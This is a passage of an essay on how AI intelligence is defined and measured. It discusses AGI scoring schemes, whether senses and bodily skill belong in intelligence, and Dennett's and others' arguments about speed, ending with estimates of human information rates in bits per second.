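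*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws a very different list of abilities from the same theory. It proposes a score for the generality of AI systems that gives half the weight to various kinds of reasoning and half to a single category of sensory and motor abilities, including smell, touch and movement. A system with perfect reasoning and no senses or body would score 50%. CHC theory sorts abilities without ranking their importance, so it doesn't determine which weighting is right. Hendrycks and colleagues describe their equal weights as one of many reasonable choices.

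Still, a list that psychologists drew up before the dispute about AI has a clear advantage. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that nobody can shorten such a list unnoticed after seeing what a particular system does well, so a system can't pass by excelling only at tasks chosen to suit it. Chen and colleagues' phrase "almost all cognitive tasks" offers less protection because it doesn't specify which tasks are the exceptions. But a theory about people can't determine how to adapt the tests for machines or how to weight them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* asks researchers to disclose those decisions.

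When the aim is to find out how much a system resembles a person, a human pace counts in its favour. Donvito and Lieto (2026), in *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models*, rate computer models of how people understand analogies and metaphors. A model does better on one part of their scale if it makes the same kinds of mistakes as people and takes similar amounts of time. This suits their aim of explaining human thought, but as a measure of intelligence it would have the fault that Turing saw in his own game, because it would penalise a machine for being faster or more accurate than a person.

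### Penalising uneven profiles

Adding up points lets strengths make up for weaknesses. An AI system with full marks for nine abilities and zero for storing memories would score 90%, although, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, it would have a kind of amnesia. They compare a mind to an engine, whose power depends on its weakest parts. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, builds this idea into the calculation by replacing the ordinary average with a family of averages:

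AGI_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s_n^p) ÷ n)^(1/p)

- s₁ to s_n are the scores for the separate abilities, each from 0 to 100.
- n is the number of abilities.
- p determines how far a strength can make up for a weakness. The lower p is, the more a weak ability pulls the result down.

With p = 1, this is the ordinary average. With p = −1, it is the harmonic mean, which stays close to the lowest scores. The formula doesn't work at p = 0, so Fourati uses the geometric mean there, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores. A system that scores 62.5 on both of two abilities gets 62.5 for all three values of p, while one that scores 100 and 25 gets 62.5 for p = 1, 50 for p = 0 and 40 for p = −1.

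The final score is the average of these results over all values of p from −1 to 1. Fourati applied this method to the ratings in an earlier version of *A Definition of AGI*, where GPT-5 scored 58%. GPT-5's result falls from 58% at p = 1 to 16% at p = 0 and roughly zero at p = −1, so its final score is 24%, compared with 7% for GPT-4.

Most of the drop comes from GPT-5's zero for storing memories. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. The final score depends heavily on that number. If a zero counted as 1%, which is within the error of most tests, GPT-5 would score about 36%. As support, Fourati cites GPT-5's scores of 10% to 18% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which are closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence, because percentages on different tests have no fixed relation to each other, and harder puzzles would have given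 the same model a lower score.

Fourati also suggests that 24% is too high, because each ability's score is itself an ordinary average. Using the geometric mean within each ability reduces GPT-5's hearing score from 60% to almost nothing, because the model got no points for music, rhythm or telling speech sounds apart. But by the same method, a person who got full marks for every part of hearing except judging music, and none for that, would score only about 25% for hearing if the parts keep their original weights, and about 6% if they all count equally.

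The engine comparison is convincing where one ability depends on another, as when following a long argument requires remembering how it began. But a formula that treats every low score alike can't establish whether deafness or a slow reaction to flashing lights holds back reasoning in the same way, because that depends on how minds work.

### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

In March 2026, a Google DeepMind group that includes Shane Legg, who co-wrote the mathematical definition of universal intelligence, proposed a different list. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) draws on neuroscience and experimental psychology as well as intelligence tests. Eight of its ten faculties are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving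 and social cognition, combine several of these.

Burnell and colleagues left speed out of their ten faculties because it "does not fit perfectly as a cognitive faculty". They accept that it depends partly on cognition, since someone who picks a good strategy finishes sooner, but it also depends on hardware and network speed. They still want researchers to measure it on every task, because a self-driving car has to notice a hazard in time, and a program that books a flight in a minute is more useful than one that takes six hours.

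Bodily movement falls under generation, which covers everything a system puts out, including text, speech, computer commands and the control of a body or robot. Burnell and colleagues say that this faculty concerns how well a system carries out an action, while reasoning and planning determine which action to attempt. Perception includes sight and hearing, but the first version of the list mentions touch, smell and the sense of temperature only briefly, because their importance for intelligent behaviour is unclear. A footnote adds that a system may not need every form of input to behave intelligently, although each extra one will probably help. In the terms of this inquiry, any particular sense is therefore enabling rather than constitutive.

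Burnell and colleagues also treat text as a separate form of input. People need eyes to read print or fingers to read braille, whereas a language model receives text directly. They accept this difference and ask only that the model understand the text at least as well as a person who reads it. They also recognize that a list of abilities based on people will miss those that only machines have, such as perceiving a scene with lidar, which measures distances with laser light.

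Burnell and colleagues propose giving the AI system's tasks, under the same conditions, to a large sample of adults who have finished secondary school and are representative of the population. For each faculty, they would report what percentage of the sample the system outperforms, without adding the results up. A system might be in the 99th percentile for reasoning and the 20th for social cognition. The profiles they published are of imaginary systems, because good tests did not yet exist for several faculties, including learning, attention and metacognition.

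A percentile is easier to interpret than a share of 100 points, but requiring high percentiles in every faculty is stricter than it looks. One of their landmarks is a system that beats the median person in all ten faculties. Half the sample is above the median in any one faculty, so if the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above it in all ten. Mental abilities tend to be correlated, so the true share would be larger, but many people of normal intelligence would still fall short because of a poor memory or awkwardness with strangers. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing machines with individual people, who all have weaknesses.

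The two frameworks also disagree about substitutes for human abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues test whether a machine has particular human abilities, and are suspicious of what they call "capability contortions", in which a model uses one strength to hide a weakness. For example, a model that cannot form lasting memories might keep a long record in its working memory. Burnell and colleagues care about what a system accomplishes rather than how, and would test it together with its built-in tools. They recognise that this creates problems. A system that looks up every historical date online demonstrates search rather than memory, so the people in the comparison would need the same tools. If a substitute works as well as the original in every situation, it is hard to see why it should count against a machine's intelligence. The long record is a poor substitute mainly because it becomes slow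 and unreliable over days or weeks of work.

### A deaf or blind scholar

A historian who has been deaf from birth could read six languages and transform her subject. On *A Definition of AGI*'s list, she would still lose most or all of the ten points for hearing and two more for remembering sounds, so she would score about 88% even if she did everything else perfectly. GPT-5 gets six points for hearing, so it would score higher than her on that ability. A blind colleague would lose the ten points for vision, most of the four for visual working memory, and some of those for speed. Neither is less intelligent than a hearing and sighted historian who does the same work.

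Fourati's measure makes the problem much worse. Someone with full marks for nine abilities and zero for hearing gets about 38%, the same as someone whose only zero is for reasoning. The result also depends on how finely the list divides the senses. If the list combined vision and hearing into a single ability called perception, the same deaf historian would get half marks for it and about 92% overall.

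Under Google DeepMind's approach, she would score near the bottom of the sample on every task with sound, which would lower her perception score. Block's paralysed mathematician would do badly at generation, which includes control of the body. Burnell and colleagues write that a system that lags behind people in even one faculty clearly cannot match the generality of human intelligence. Applied to people, this standard would count against both scholars. Their footnote about forms of input supports the opposite conclusion, which is more plausible.

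One way to repair the tests is to let people show an ability through a different sense. A conversation in sign language shows the same command of language as a conversation in speech, and *Intelligence across humans and machines* lists knowledge of signing and skill in lip-reading among the narrow abilities in CHC theory. A fair tester could give the historian credit for signing where others get it for speaking. Signing would not help her with the questions about rhythm and melody, but those questions test whether someone can deal with sound. She can still detect a pattern or an odd one out in numbers, gestures or pictures.

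The best defense of the tests is that the separate scores matter, not the total. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a single figure can mislead and recommend publishing the separate scores. They also define what a machine needs to match an educated adult across the board, not what it needs to be intelligent at all. A reader who sees full marks for reasoning, knowledge and memory beside a zero for hearing will conclude that the historian is brilliant and deaf, and would draw a very different conclusion from full marks for hearing and a zero for reasoning.

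If this reply is right, the tests still work as descriptions, but they don't define intelligence. To read the two profiles differently, we have to know already that reasoning is central to intelligence and hearing is not. The list doesn't show this, since it gives both ten points. If a zero for hearing doesn't make the historian less intelligent, it is not by itself a reason to deny intelligence to a model that handles only text. The historian still has her other senses and a body, while a text-only model has neither. That difference could matter if a mind needs some contact with the world, but it doesn't support counting the senses one by one.

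### Bodily-kinaesthetic intelligence

Hendrycks and colleagues mention the bodily abilities in Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences as one of the faculties they exclude. Gardner, an American psychologist, proposed in 1983 that people have at least seven intelligences, which develop largely independently. They concern language, logic and mathematics, music, space, movement, other people and oneself. He understood an intelligence, roughly, as an ability to solve problems or make things that a culture values. Bodily-kinaesthetic intelligence is the skilled use of one's own body and of objects, as in dancers, athletes, surgeons and craftspeople. Part of his evidence was that brain damage can leave people unable to make skilled movements even though their muscles work and they understand what they are being asked to do.

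Gardner's theory treats using a body well as an intelligence in itself, not merely a help to intelligence or a sign of it. Critics have replied that he gave a new name to what everyone else calls talent. He answered that he would accept the word "talent" as long as people used it for logic and language too. This demand for consistency is fair, because the fact that schools reward mathematics more than dancing is no reason to call only mathematics intelligence.

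Evidence from brain damage shows that the control of movement is partly separate from other abilities, but not that it should be called an intelligence. Brain damage can also take away colour vision alone, and nobody concludes that people have a colour intelligence. Scores on very different mental tests also tend to rise and fall together, which counts against the claim of independence. Gardner objected that such tests nearly always rely on language and logic, even when they are supposed to measure something else.

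Even if Gardner is right, his theory does little to support the claim that the body is part of general intelligence. If the intelligences are largely independent, a person can lose the bodily one and keep the others. A paralysed mathematician would lack bodily intelligence but have a great deal of mathematical intelligence, and so would a machine that proves theorems but cannot tie a shoelace.

Skilled movement also depends on more than intelligence. A dancer needs strong legs and flexible joints, and a welding robot repeats a movement more exactly than any surgeon without being intelligent. A choreographer who can no longer walk may still compose a dance and correct the dancers' timing, which suggests that much of the thinking about movement doesn't require the ability to perform it. Deciding and acting are hardest to separate when a surgeon changes the pressure of the scalpel from moment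 to moment as the tissue gives way. The surgeon meets and solves the problem within the movement itself, and it would be arbitrary to deny that this can be intelligent. But this is one kind of problem among many, and a robot with sensitive enough hands and the right training could also solve it.

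## Whether speed is part of intelligence

Some problems have deadlines, and a correct answer that comes too late may be worth no more than a wrong one. A surgeon, for example, has to work out the right pressure for the scalpel before the tissue tears. None of the main definitions examined so far takes clock time into account, and Google DeepMind's researchers left speed off their list of faculties partly because it depends on hardware. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that speed is essential to intelligence, though his argument gives no special status to human speed.

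### Four things called speed

Latency, the time before an answer starts, may have nothing to do with thinking. A physicist on Mars could not answer a question from Earth in less than about six minutes, because radio signals take at least three minutes each way, but she would be as good at physics as she was on Earth. Throughput, or output per second, depends on the channel as well as the thinker. Most people, for example, can speak faster than they can type with one finger.

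Speed of learning can refer to how much information a learner needs or how much time it takes to learn. Chollet's definition includes the amount of information but not the time. A learner can be slow by one measure and fast by the other. For example, a language model needs far more text than a child does to learn a language, but its developers can train it on that text in months.

Developers can also run many copies of one model at once. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted in January 2026 that computing clusters could run millions of copies by about 2027, according to Fortune (2026). Extra copies raise the total output without speeding up any single train of thought. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, but ten people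 searching side by side would find it only a bit sooner than one. According to the guide, companies and governments also tend to move slowly compared with the people in them.

### Dennett's argument from deadlines

Dennett (1987), in *Fast Thinking*, a chapter of his book *The Intentional Stance*, considers the two-dimensional beings of Edwin Abbott's story *Flatland*. A sceptic had objected that such beings could not be intelligent, because on a flat surface you cannot connect even five things each to each other without wires crossing. Dennett replies that signals can take turns at the crossings, as cars do at traffic lights. A flat brain could therefore have any connections you like, but it would be slower. That would not matter if time were no object. But Dennett thinks speed is "of the essence" for intelligence, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

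1. An intelligent being has to work out what matters in its surroundings and act on it.
2. The surroundings keep changing, so many of its problems have deadlines.
3. A being that keeps missing the deadlines cannot fend for itself, however complex its thinking is.
4. A being that cannot fend for itself is not practically intelligent.
5. Therefore practical intelligence requires enough speed to keep up with the surroundings.

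Speed matters here only relative to the pace of events. Dennett says that an intelligent being could slow down a hundredfold and lose nothing if the events that mattered also unfolded a hundred times more slowly, but that in our world the same being would be "worse than moronic".

Dennett's requirement does not support the speed argument from the beginning of this inquiry, which treats any difference in pace as a difference in kind. A machine that thinks faster than people do can meet every deadline they meet. Only a machine that is too slow could fail the requirement, and faster hardware would fix that if someone could build it.

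Dennett was not sure that anyone could build it from electronic parts. The brain works on millions of signals at once. He cited an estimate by the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski that it performs 10^15 operations per second, a hundred thousand times as many as the parallel computers of the 1980s. If the molecules inside each neuron also did important computing, the figure would be much higher, and chips might never catch up. Dennett considered this unlikely but not disproved. He was willing to bet that if he ever met anything with the quick wits of C-3PO, the robot in *Star Wars*, an organic brain would be controlling it.

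Electronic computers now hold spoken conversations and steer cars through city traffic, where they must react in time. C-3PO can do more than that, so Dennett has not exactly lost his bet, but the worry about speed looks much weaker than it did in 1987. Even if he had been right, the limit would have applied only to electronic computers. He himself suggested that engineers might have to switch to organic computing.

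### The slow twin

Dennett then imagines one program running on two machines, one about a million times slower than the other. The slow one might be made of beer cans tied together with string, an example he borrows from the philosopher John Searle. Both machines compute the same function, so in one sense they have the same capabilities. But only the fast one can guide a body through the real world. For this reason, Dennett says, we may call the fast machine literally a mind and withhold "that honorific" from the slow one.

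| Task | Human pace | A thousand times slower | A million times slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a simple question | 1 second | 17 minutes | 11.6 days |
| Choose a chess move | 1 minute | 17 hours | 1.9 years |
| Explain why there are infinitely many primes | 3 minutes | 2 days | 5.7 years |
| Write a doctoral thesis | 4 years | 4,000 years | 4 million years |

The slow twin would also have trouble taking in the question. It would need more than eleven days to process one second of sights and sounds, so someone would have to record each scene and play it back at a millionth of normal speed.

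If engineers connected the twin to a simulated world that ran a million times slower than ours, it would steer a simulated body as skilfully as the fast machine steers a real one, without any change inside it. This suggests that the twin had the intelligence all along and lacked only the opportunity to use it. Slowing the surroundings is closer to repairing a paralysed person's nerves than to teaching someone a new skill. Practical intelligence, in Dennett's sense, resembles weight because it depends on where the thinker is, while Block's notion of a capacity is more like mass, which is the same on the Moon as on Earth.

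But this reasoning does not hold for every ability. Catching a ball, steering and calming a quarrel before it turns into a fight all have time limits. Someone who needs the ball to take a month to cross the room does not have the ability to catch it, so the twin lacks these abilities in our world. Proving a theorem and designing a bridge have very loose time limits or none, so the twin can do both given enough time. If general intelligence is the ability to solve many different kinds of problem, extreme slowness makes the twin less generally intelligent without making its reasoning any worse.

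Chess allows a direct comparison because people play it both with and without tight deadlines. In a blitz game, each player has a few minutes for the whole game, and even a mind only ten times slower than its opponent would soon run out of time. In correspondence chess, players send their moves by post or over the internet and often have days for each one. A mind a thousand times slower than a person could give every move the equivalent of a minute's thought and still reply within a day, so its opponent would have no reason to suspect it was slow. Dennett's slow twin would need about 76 years to choose 40 moves this way, but it would play the same moves as its fast twin.

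The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a chess program that Turing wrote in the 1940s for a "paper machine", meaning a person who follows written instructions with pencil and paper and need not know how to play. An electronic computer following the same instructions would arrive at the same moves much faster.

Slowness does more harm to a machine that has to learn. If the slow twin's parts lasted 80 years, it would do about 42 minutes' worth of human thinking before they wore out. It could not learn a language or a trade, so it would have to rely on whatever its builders had put into it. Speed is an enabling trait here because it lets a learner fit enough experience into its lifetime.

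Tim Maudlin, who later used the lookup table against Chen and colleagues, disagreed with Dennett in 1989. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that even extreme slowness does not violate any necessary condition on thinking or consciousness. This is plausible if thinking is a process, because a process can be very slow and still be the same process, as when a glacier flows too slowly for anyone to see. Dennett could accept this and still say that such a slow thinker would be useless in traffic. Dennett's word "honorific" suggests he thought there was some choice about whether to call the slow twin a mind.

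### The Chinese room and the luminous room

Dennett was replying to Searle's best-known argument. In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990), Searle imagines sitting in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He matches the symbols to those in the book by shape and passes out the answers it prescribes. The answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of them. A computer running the rule book as a program only manipulates symbols as he does, so Searle concludes that no computer understands Chinese just by running a program. Some critics reply that the whole room understands Chinese even if Searle doesn't. He answers that he could memorise the rule book, do everything in his head and still have no idea what the symbols mean.

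A man looking up rules in a book would need an absurdly long time to answer. Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, report that Searle considers this irrelevant because a slow thinker should still be a real thinker. They respond with a parody in which a critic tries to refute the physicist James Clerk Maxwell's 1864 suggestion that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The critic takes a magnet into a dark room, moves it up and down, sees nothing, and concludes that electromagnetic waves cannot be light.

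The critic would have been wrong, because the moving magnet does produce waves. It just moves about 10^15 times too slowly for human eyes to see them. If the critic's hand goes up and down once a second, each wave is 300,000 kilometres long, whereas a wave of visible light is less than a thousandth of a millimetre long. The psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks that Searle made the same mistake by slowing the computation down until people no longer recognise it as understanding, because the understanding they know is much faster.

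The luminous room shows that failing to notice understanding at an unfamiliar speed is poor evidence that there is none. It does not show that the Chinese room understands, and the Churchlands agree with Searle that it doesn't. They think a machine that applies rules to symbols one step at a time is the wrong kind of machine. They are more hopeful about a crowd of people imitating a brain, with one person for each neuron and a child carrying messages for each connection. This would take at least 10^14 people, more than 10,000 times the Earth's population. But they say the result might be a "large, slow, oddly made but still functional brain", and that we should expect it to think if it received proper inputs.

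Their comparison also counts against treating speed as essential to thought. The magnet's long waves and visible light are the same kind of wave at different frequencies, and they seem different to us because our eyes detect only the light. If slow and fast thinking are related in the same way, they differ only in degree.

Searle replies that the two cases differ because light has physical causes and effects, while symbols considered purely as symbols have none, apart from leading to the next step of a program. If the Churchlands mean the abstract program, he argues, it has no physical powers and so cannot give off anything. If they mean the physical machine, they have abandoned the view he was attacking, that only the program matters.

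The usual answer to Searle is that a running program is a physical process, unlike a program on a shelf. The philosopher David Chalmers parodies Searle's reasoning by arguing that a recipe is only a set of symbols, and symbols aren't enough to make anything crumbly, so nobody could get a crumbly cake by following a recipe. Dennett makes a similar point, and speed illustrates it, because an abstract program has no speed until something runs it. Dennett says that to produce a mind, the right program has to run fast enough to deal with its inputs and outputs as they arrive. So he and Searle agree that a mind takes more than an abstract program, but Searle would not accept that speed is what's missing. In his view, the man in the room would understand no more Chinese if he worked a million times faster. If Searle is right, people differ in principle from anything that merely runs a program, for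 reasons other than speed.

### Faster than human thought

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the computer scientist and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge asks whether speed could make up for a lack of ability. He imagines running a dog's mind at very high speed and doubts that "a thousand years of doggy living" would produce any human insight. He calls a mind that only thinks faster than people "weakly superhuman". A strongly superhuman mind would be better in some deeper way that he finds hard to describe.

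Weak superhumanity could still be formidable. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked up at home by captors who think a million times more slowly. Every half-minute for the captors would give the prisoner about a year to plan an escape. Vinge also mentions that someone might build a human equivalent out of weak hardware by accepting a being that was "literally slow", so he evidently thought that a slow mind could still be a human equivalent.

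The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a similar distinction in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 5* summarises a speed superintelligence as one that does what a human does, but faster. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that are beyond people in practice, much as people can do things that are beyond other animals. *Quality superintelligence*, an online entry by Pablo and Leo that cites Bostrom's book, also requires a quality superintelligence to be at least as fast as a typical human mind. A system with deeper insight than any person would therefore not qualify if it needed a century for each answer. The requirement makes sense in a book about machines that might transform the world, but it doesn't show that such a slow system would lack intelligence.

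A sped-up dog gains so little because speed alone only brings forward what a mind would have reached anyway. A person given a thousand extra years could learn mathematics, invent better methods and build tools, and so solve problems that had been out of reach. Bostrom thinks speed superintelligence and quality superintelligence could each eventually lead to the other, so both could indirectly carry out the same tasks. This is plausible for minds that can already do research, unlike a dog's.

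Extra speed barely helps with some problems, even when the thinker knows exactly what to do. If the only method is to try every combination of yes-or-no choices, a thinker a million times faster can handle only about 20 more choices in the same time, because 2^20 is about a million. With the same speedup, a chess program that examined every line of play, with about 35 legal moves in each position, would see almost four moves further ahead, counting both sides' moves. A better way of ruling out bad moves can reduce the work by much more than a factor of a million.

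Amodei also separates speed from ability. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) lists the properties of the "powerful AI" he expected, and he repeated the list in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). The list begins with "pure intelligence", which means being smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Speed is a separate, later item. The system would take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and at the upper end a three-minute explanation of a proof would take less than two seconds.

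Amodei adds that the physical world may hold such a system back. If an experiment requires cells to grow for a week, a mind running at a hundred times human speed waits almost two years in its own thinking time. *Superintelligence 5* mentions that such a mind might partly cope with a world that seems very slow by being tiny or living in a virtual world. The slow twin had the opposite problem, which a slower world would have solved.

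### One model on different chips

Fast components do not guarantee a fast system. Bostrom's book put the components of digital minds at ten million times the speed of neurons. But Churchland and Churchland observed in 1990 that although signals travelled about a million times faster in a computer than in a brain, computer simulations of vision took far longer than people to recognise objects. The brain made up for its slow parts by using a great many of them at once.

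Running a model on a different kind of chip can change its speed, but it is still the same model because the numbers it learned in training stay the same. In May 2025 the chipmaker Cerebras announced that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had measured Meta's language model Llama 4 Maverick at about 2,500 tokens per second on Cerebras chips and about 1,000 on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. At those speeds, a thousand-token answer would take 0.4 seconds on the Cerebras chips and one second on the Nvidia chips.

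If the rate of output were part of intelligence, a model would become more intelligent whenever its owner moved it to faster chips, even though its answers were no better. It would also become less intelligent at busy times of day, when many users share the same machines. It is more natural to say that the model's intelligence stays the same and the service gets better or worse. The answers may differ in wording, because models usually choose their words partly at random and different chips round numbers slightly differently, but neither effect tends to make the faster chip's answers better.

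However, faster hardware can improve a model's answers when a deadline cuts its reasoning short, which is a small-scale version of Dennett's point. Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and often do better when they can write more. If each system had only one second, the faster chips would allow 2,500 tokens of reasoning and the slower ones 1,000, so the faster system might well give the better answer.

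Yorick Wilks, a computer scientist replying to Bostrom, is even more doubtful that speed has much to do with intelligence (Wilks, 2019). He argues that recognising patterns depends on efficient and reliable retrieval from memory, and that enough machines working in parallel can always supply more raw speed. The second claim holds for work that divides into independent parts, such as searching a million documents, but extra machines can't do much to speed up a proof in which each step depends on the one before.

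### Putting a clock in the test

Legg and Hutter's formula ignores clock time because each environment waits for the agent to act. José Hernández-Orallo, who devised the C-Test, and David Dowe designed a related test that takes real time into account. *Measuring Universal Intelligence* (2010) describes the test, which is meant for any natural or artificial system, including very slow and very fast ones. The agent still exchanges symbols with a series of environments and collects rewards, but each session lasts for a fixed amount of real time. The environments get harder when the agent does well and easier when it does badly, and the sessions grow longer as the test goes on. An examiner can stop at any time and take the current estimate, which becomes more reliable with more testing.

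In a timed test, a fast but stupid agent might do well by pressing buttons at random thousands of times. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore allow negative as well as positive rewards, and balance the environments so that random behaviour earns nothing on average at any speed. An agent might also get a few lucky rewards and then do nothing for the rest of the session to protect its average, so they adjust the average to remove this advantage.

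The resulting score combines how well and how quickly an agent chooses. In a one-hour session, Dennett's slow twin would do less thinking than a human does in four thousandths of a second, and examiners would learn almost nothing about its reasoning from its score. They could learn more by plotting the share of problems that a system solves against the time allowed. Two systems' curves can cross, and if one system is better in the first minute and the other after a day, neither is simply the more intelligent. Which one is more useful depends on how much time the task allows, which is little for driving and much more for finding a proof.

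Kenny Easwaran remarked at Daily Nous that well-suited behaviour presumably includes speed. If so, how much speed is enough depends on the circumstances. Ten minutes is very quick for answering a letter but very slow for responding to a fire alarm. Once a response is quick enough, making it quicker does not make it better suited to the circumstances. Nothing about this requirement excludes machines.

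### Whether a faster mind lives through more

Speed might also matter to the thinker itself, if the thinker is conscious. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagine an upload, a program that reproduces the workings of a particular human brain, and suppose that it has experiences. If it ran a thousand times faster than the original brain, it would experience about 17 minutes for every second that passed outside. The world it watched through a camera would seem to move a thousand times more slowly. If someone dropped a coffee mug, the upload could finish the newspaper and send a few emails before the mug reached the floor.

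Bostrom and Yudkowsky distinguish this subjective rate of time from a person's impression of how fast time is passing. A person on a stimulant may feel that more time has passed than really has. Bostrom and Yudkowsky suggest that the drug probably doesn't speed up the brain's basic computations much, but makes the person jump more quickly from one thought to the next. In the upload, by contrast, every step of the computation would take a thousandth of the usual time.

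Suppose the upload worked in a simulated office that ran at the same speed as the upload. After one hour on our clocks, it would have six weeks' worth of memories and finished work, and its reports would be consistent with having lived for six weeks. But it would report the same things if it had felt nothing, so its reports can't prove that it lived through six weeks. To conclude that it did, we have to assume that the amount of experience depends on the steps of the computation and not on the clock. This assumption is natural for anyone who already accepts that an upload could be conscious, but someone who thinks that feeling requires the electrochemistry of a living brain has no reason to accept it.

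Even on that assumption, the upload would not be more intelligent in the sense of solving problems that the person it was copied from could never solve. It would have more time to solve them, and more time to suffer or enjoy itself. Bostrom and Yudkowsky hold that when the duration of an experience matters morally, the relevant duration is subjective. If a court sent the upload to prison for four years by the prison's clock, it would experience 4,000 years there. Four years of its own time would take about a day and a half by that clock.

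## What studies show about speed and ability

Psychologists have been timing people for more than a century, and have found that quicker people tend to score somewhat higher on intelligence tests. Other researchers have estimated the pace of human behaviour in bits per second, a unit also used for computers, which seems to allow a direct comparison with machines.

### Ten bits per second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Twenty such answers are enough to identify one thing among about a million.

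The paper's main example is a skilled typist who copies 120 words a minute. At five characters per word, that is ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit on average, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. For example, almost any reader can supply the "t" after "elephan". Typists rely on this predictability and slow down sharply when copying random letters.

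Zheng and Meister also look at tasks that separate taking information in from acting on it, to see whether the fingers might be the bottleneck. In one contest, players study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. A record holder needed about 5.5 seconds to study the cube. Since the cube has roughly 2^65 possible arrangements, this works out to about 12 bits per second. Such players spend about as long looking as moving, which suggests that their hands are not what limits their speed.

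| Activity | Bits per second, as Zheng and Meister report them |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Pressing the right key when a lamp lights up | about 5 |
| Placing pieces in the video game Tetris | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising a shuffled deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
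| Speaking | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

The highest of these figures is about ten times the lowest, so "10 bits per second" gives only the order of magnitude. Zheng and Meister estimate that the senses take in about a billion bits per second, so people act on roughly one bit in every hundred million.

The low figure depends on what counts as information. Hitting a key slightly harder doesn't change the text, so it adds nothing to the typist's total. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) gives the example of turning one face of a Rubik's cube. The player has to steady the grip, coordinate muscles and correct the movement by touch, but the measure counts only the choice of turn. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them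 would give "a vastly higher bit rate". But he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks.

Jiang adds that these estimates all come from behaviour, so they don't show whether a faster stream of thought runs inside the head. Zheng and Meister think the feeling of such a stream is an illusion. They suggest that because a person could do any of about a thousand things in the next second, the person feels able to do them all at once.

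Bits per second do not measure how hard the thinking was. A mathematician who spends a month deciding whether a conjecture is true and then answers "yes" produces at most one bit. Someone typing random letters produces up to 4.7 bits per keystroke, more than a novelist does.

The rate also depends heavily on equipment. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, people pointed at targets on a screen with a mouse and with a brain-computer interface, which turns signals from the user into commands without any hand movement. They reached 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second with the mouse and less than 0.5 with the interface, although their intelligence had not changed.

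### Fast and slow languages

Even a large difference in speaking speed may leave the amount of information conveyed in a given time almost unchanged. In *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (2019), Coupé, Oh and colleagues recorded 170 native speakers of 17 languages, each reading aloud up to 15 short texts with similar meanings in every language. They counted the syllables per second and used separate collections of written text to estimate how much information a syllable carries in each language.

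The slowest speaker averaged about 4.3 syllables per second and the fastest 9.1, but people tend to speak faster in languages with less information per syllable. A Basque syllable carries 4.8 bits on average and a Vietnamese one 8.0, so a Basque speaker needs about 8.2 syllables per second to convey as much as a Vietnamese speaker does with 4.9. The recordings averaged 39 bits per second, with a standard deviation of 5, and the languages differed less in this rate than in syllables per second. Someone who judged speakers by syllable rate alone would greatly overestimate how much more the fast ones conveyed.

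Zheng and Meister think 39 bits per second is too high. Coupé and colleagues measured how hard each syllable is to predict from the one before it in the same word, but a listener can also use the rest of the sentence, the grammar and the topic. Zheng and Meister get only 13 bits per second for English narration at 160 words a minute, using the same method they used for the typist. Much of the gap comes from how much the listener is assumed to know already.

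### Why tokens are not bits

The same difficulty affects any comparison with language models, which output tokens. A token of ordinary English averages about four characters. Llama 4 Maverick reached 1,000 tokens per second on the slower chips. At one bit per character, that would be 4,000 bits per second, equal to the output of 400 skilled typists.

That conversion assumes a reader who can predict the model's text as well as people predict ordinary English. With the same chips and text, a reader who already had a copy of the answer would get no information, while one who found all 131,072 tokens in the vocabulary equally likely would get 17 bits from each token, or 17,000 bits per second.

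Zheng and Meister's measure also excludes variation that doesn't affect the task. If a user asks whether a number is prime and the model responds with 1,000 tokens of explanation, the answer itself may contain only one bit of information. Many of the model's random word choices matter as little to that answer as the force of a keystroke does to typed text. A fair comparison would have to fix the task first and then count only the choices that affect how well the system does it.

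Machines would still far outperform people on many tasks. Zheng and Meister note that tournaments of the video game StarCraft let programs play against people only if the programs are limited to a human rate of actions. They predict that machines will excel at everything people do, "simply because their computing power doubles every two years". Faster output doesn't imply this, because a program that chooses bad moves will lose faster if it makes more of them per second. Vinge's sped-up dog would also have a very high rate of output, but that wouldn't make it excel at everything people do.

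### Quick people and high scores

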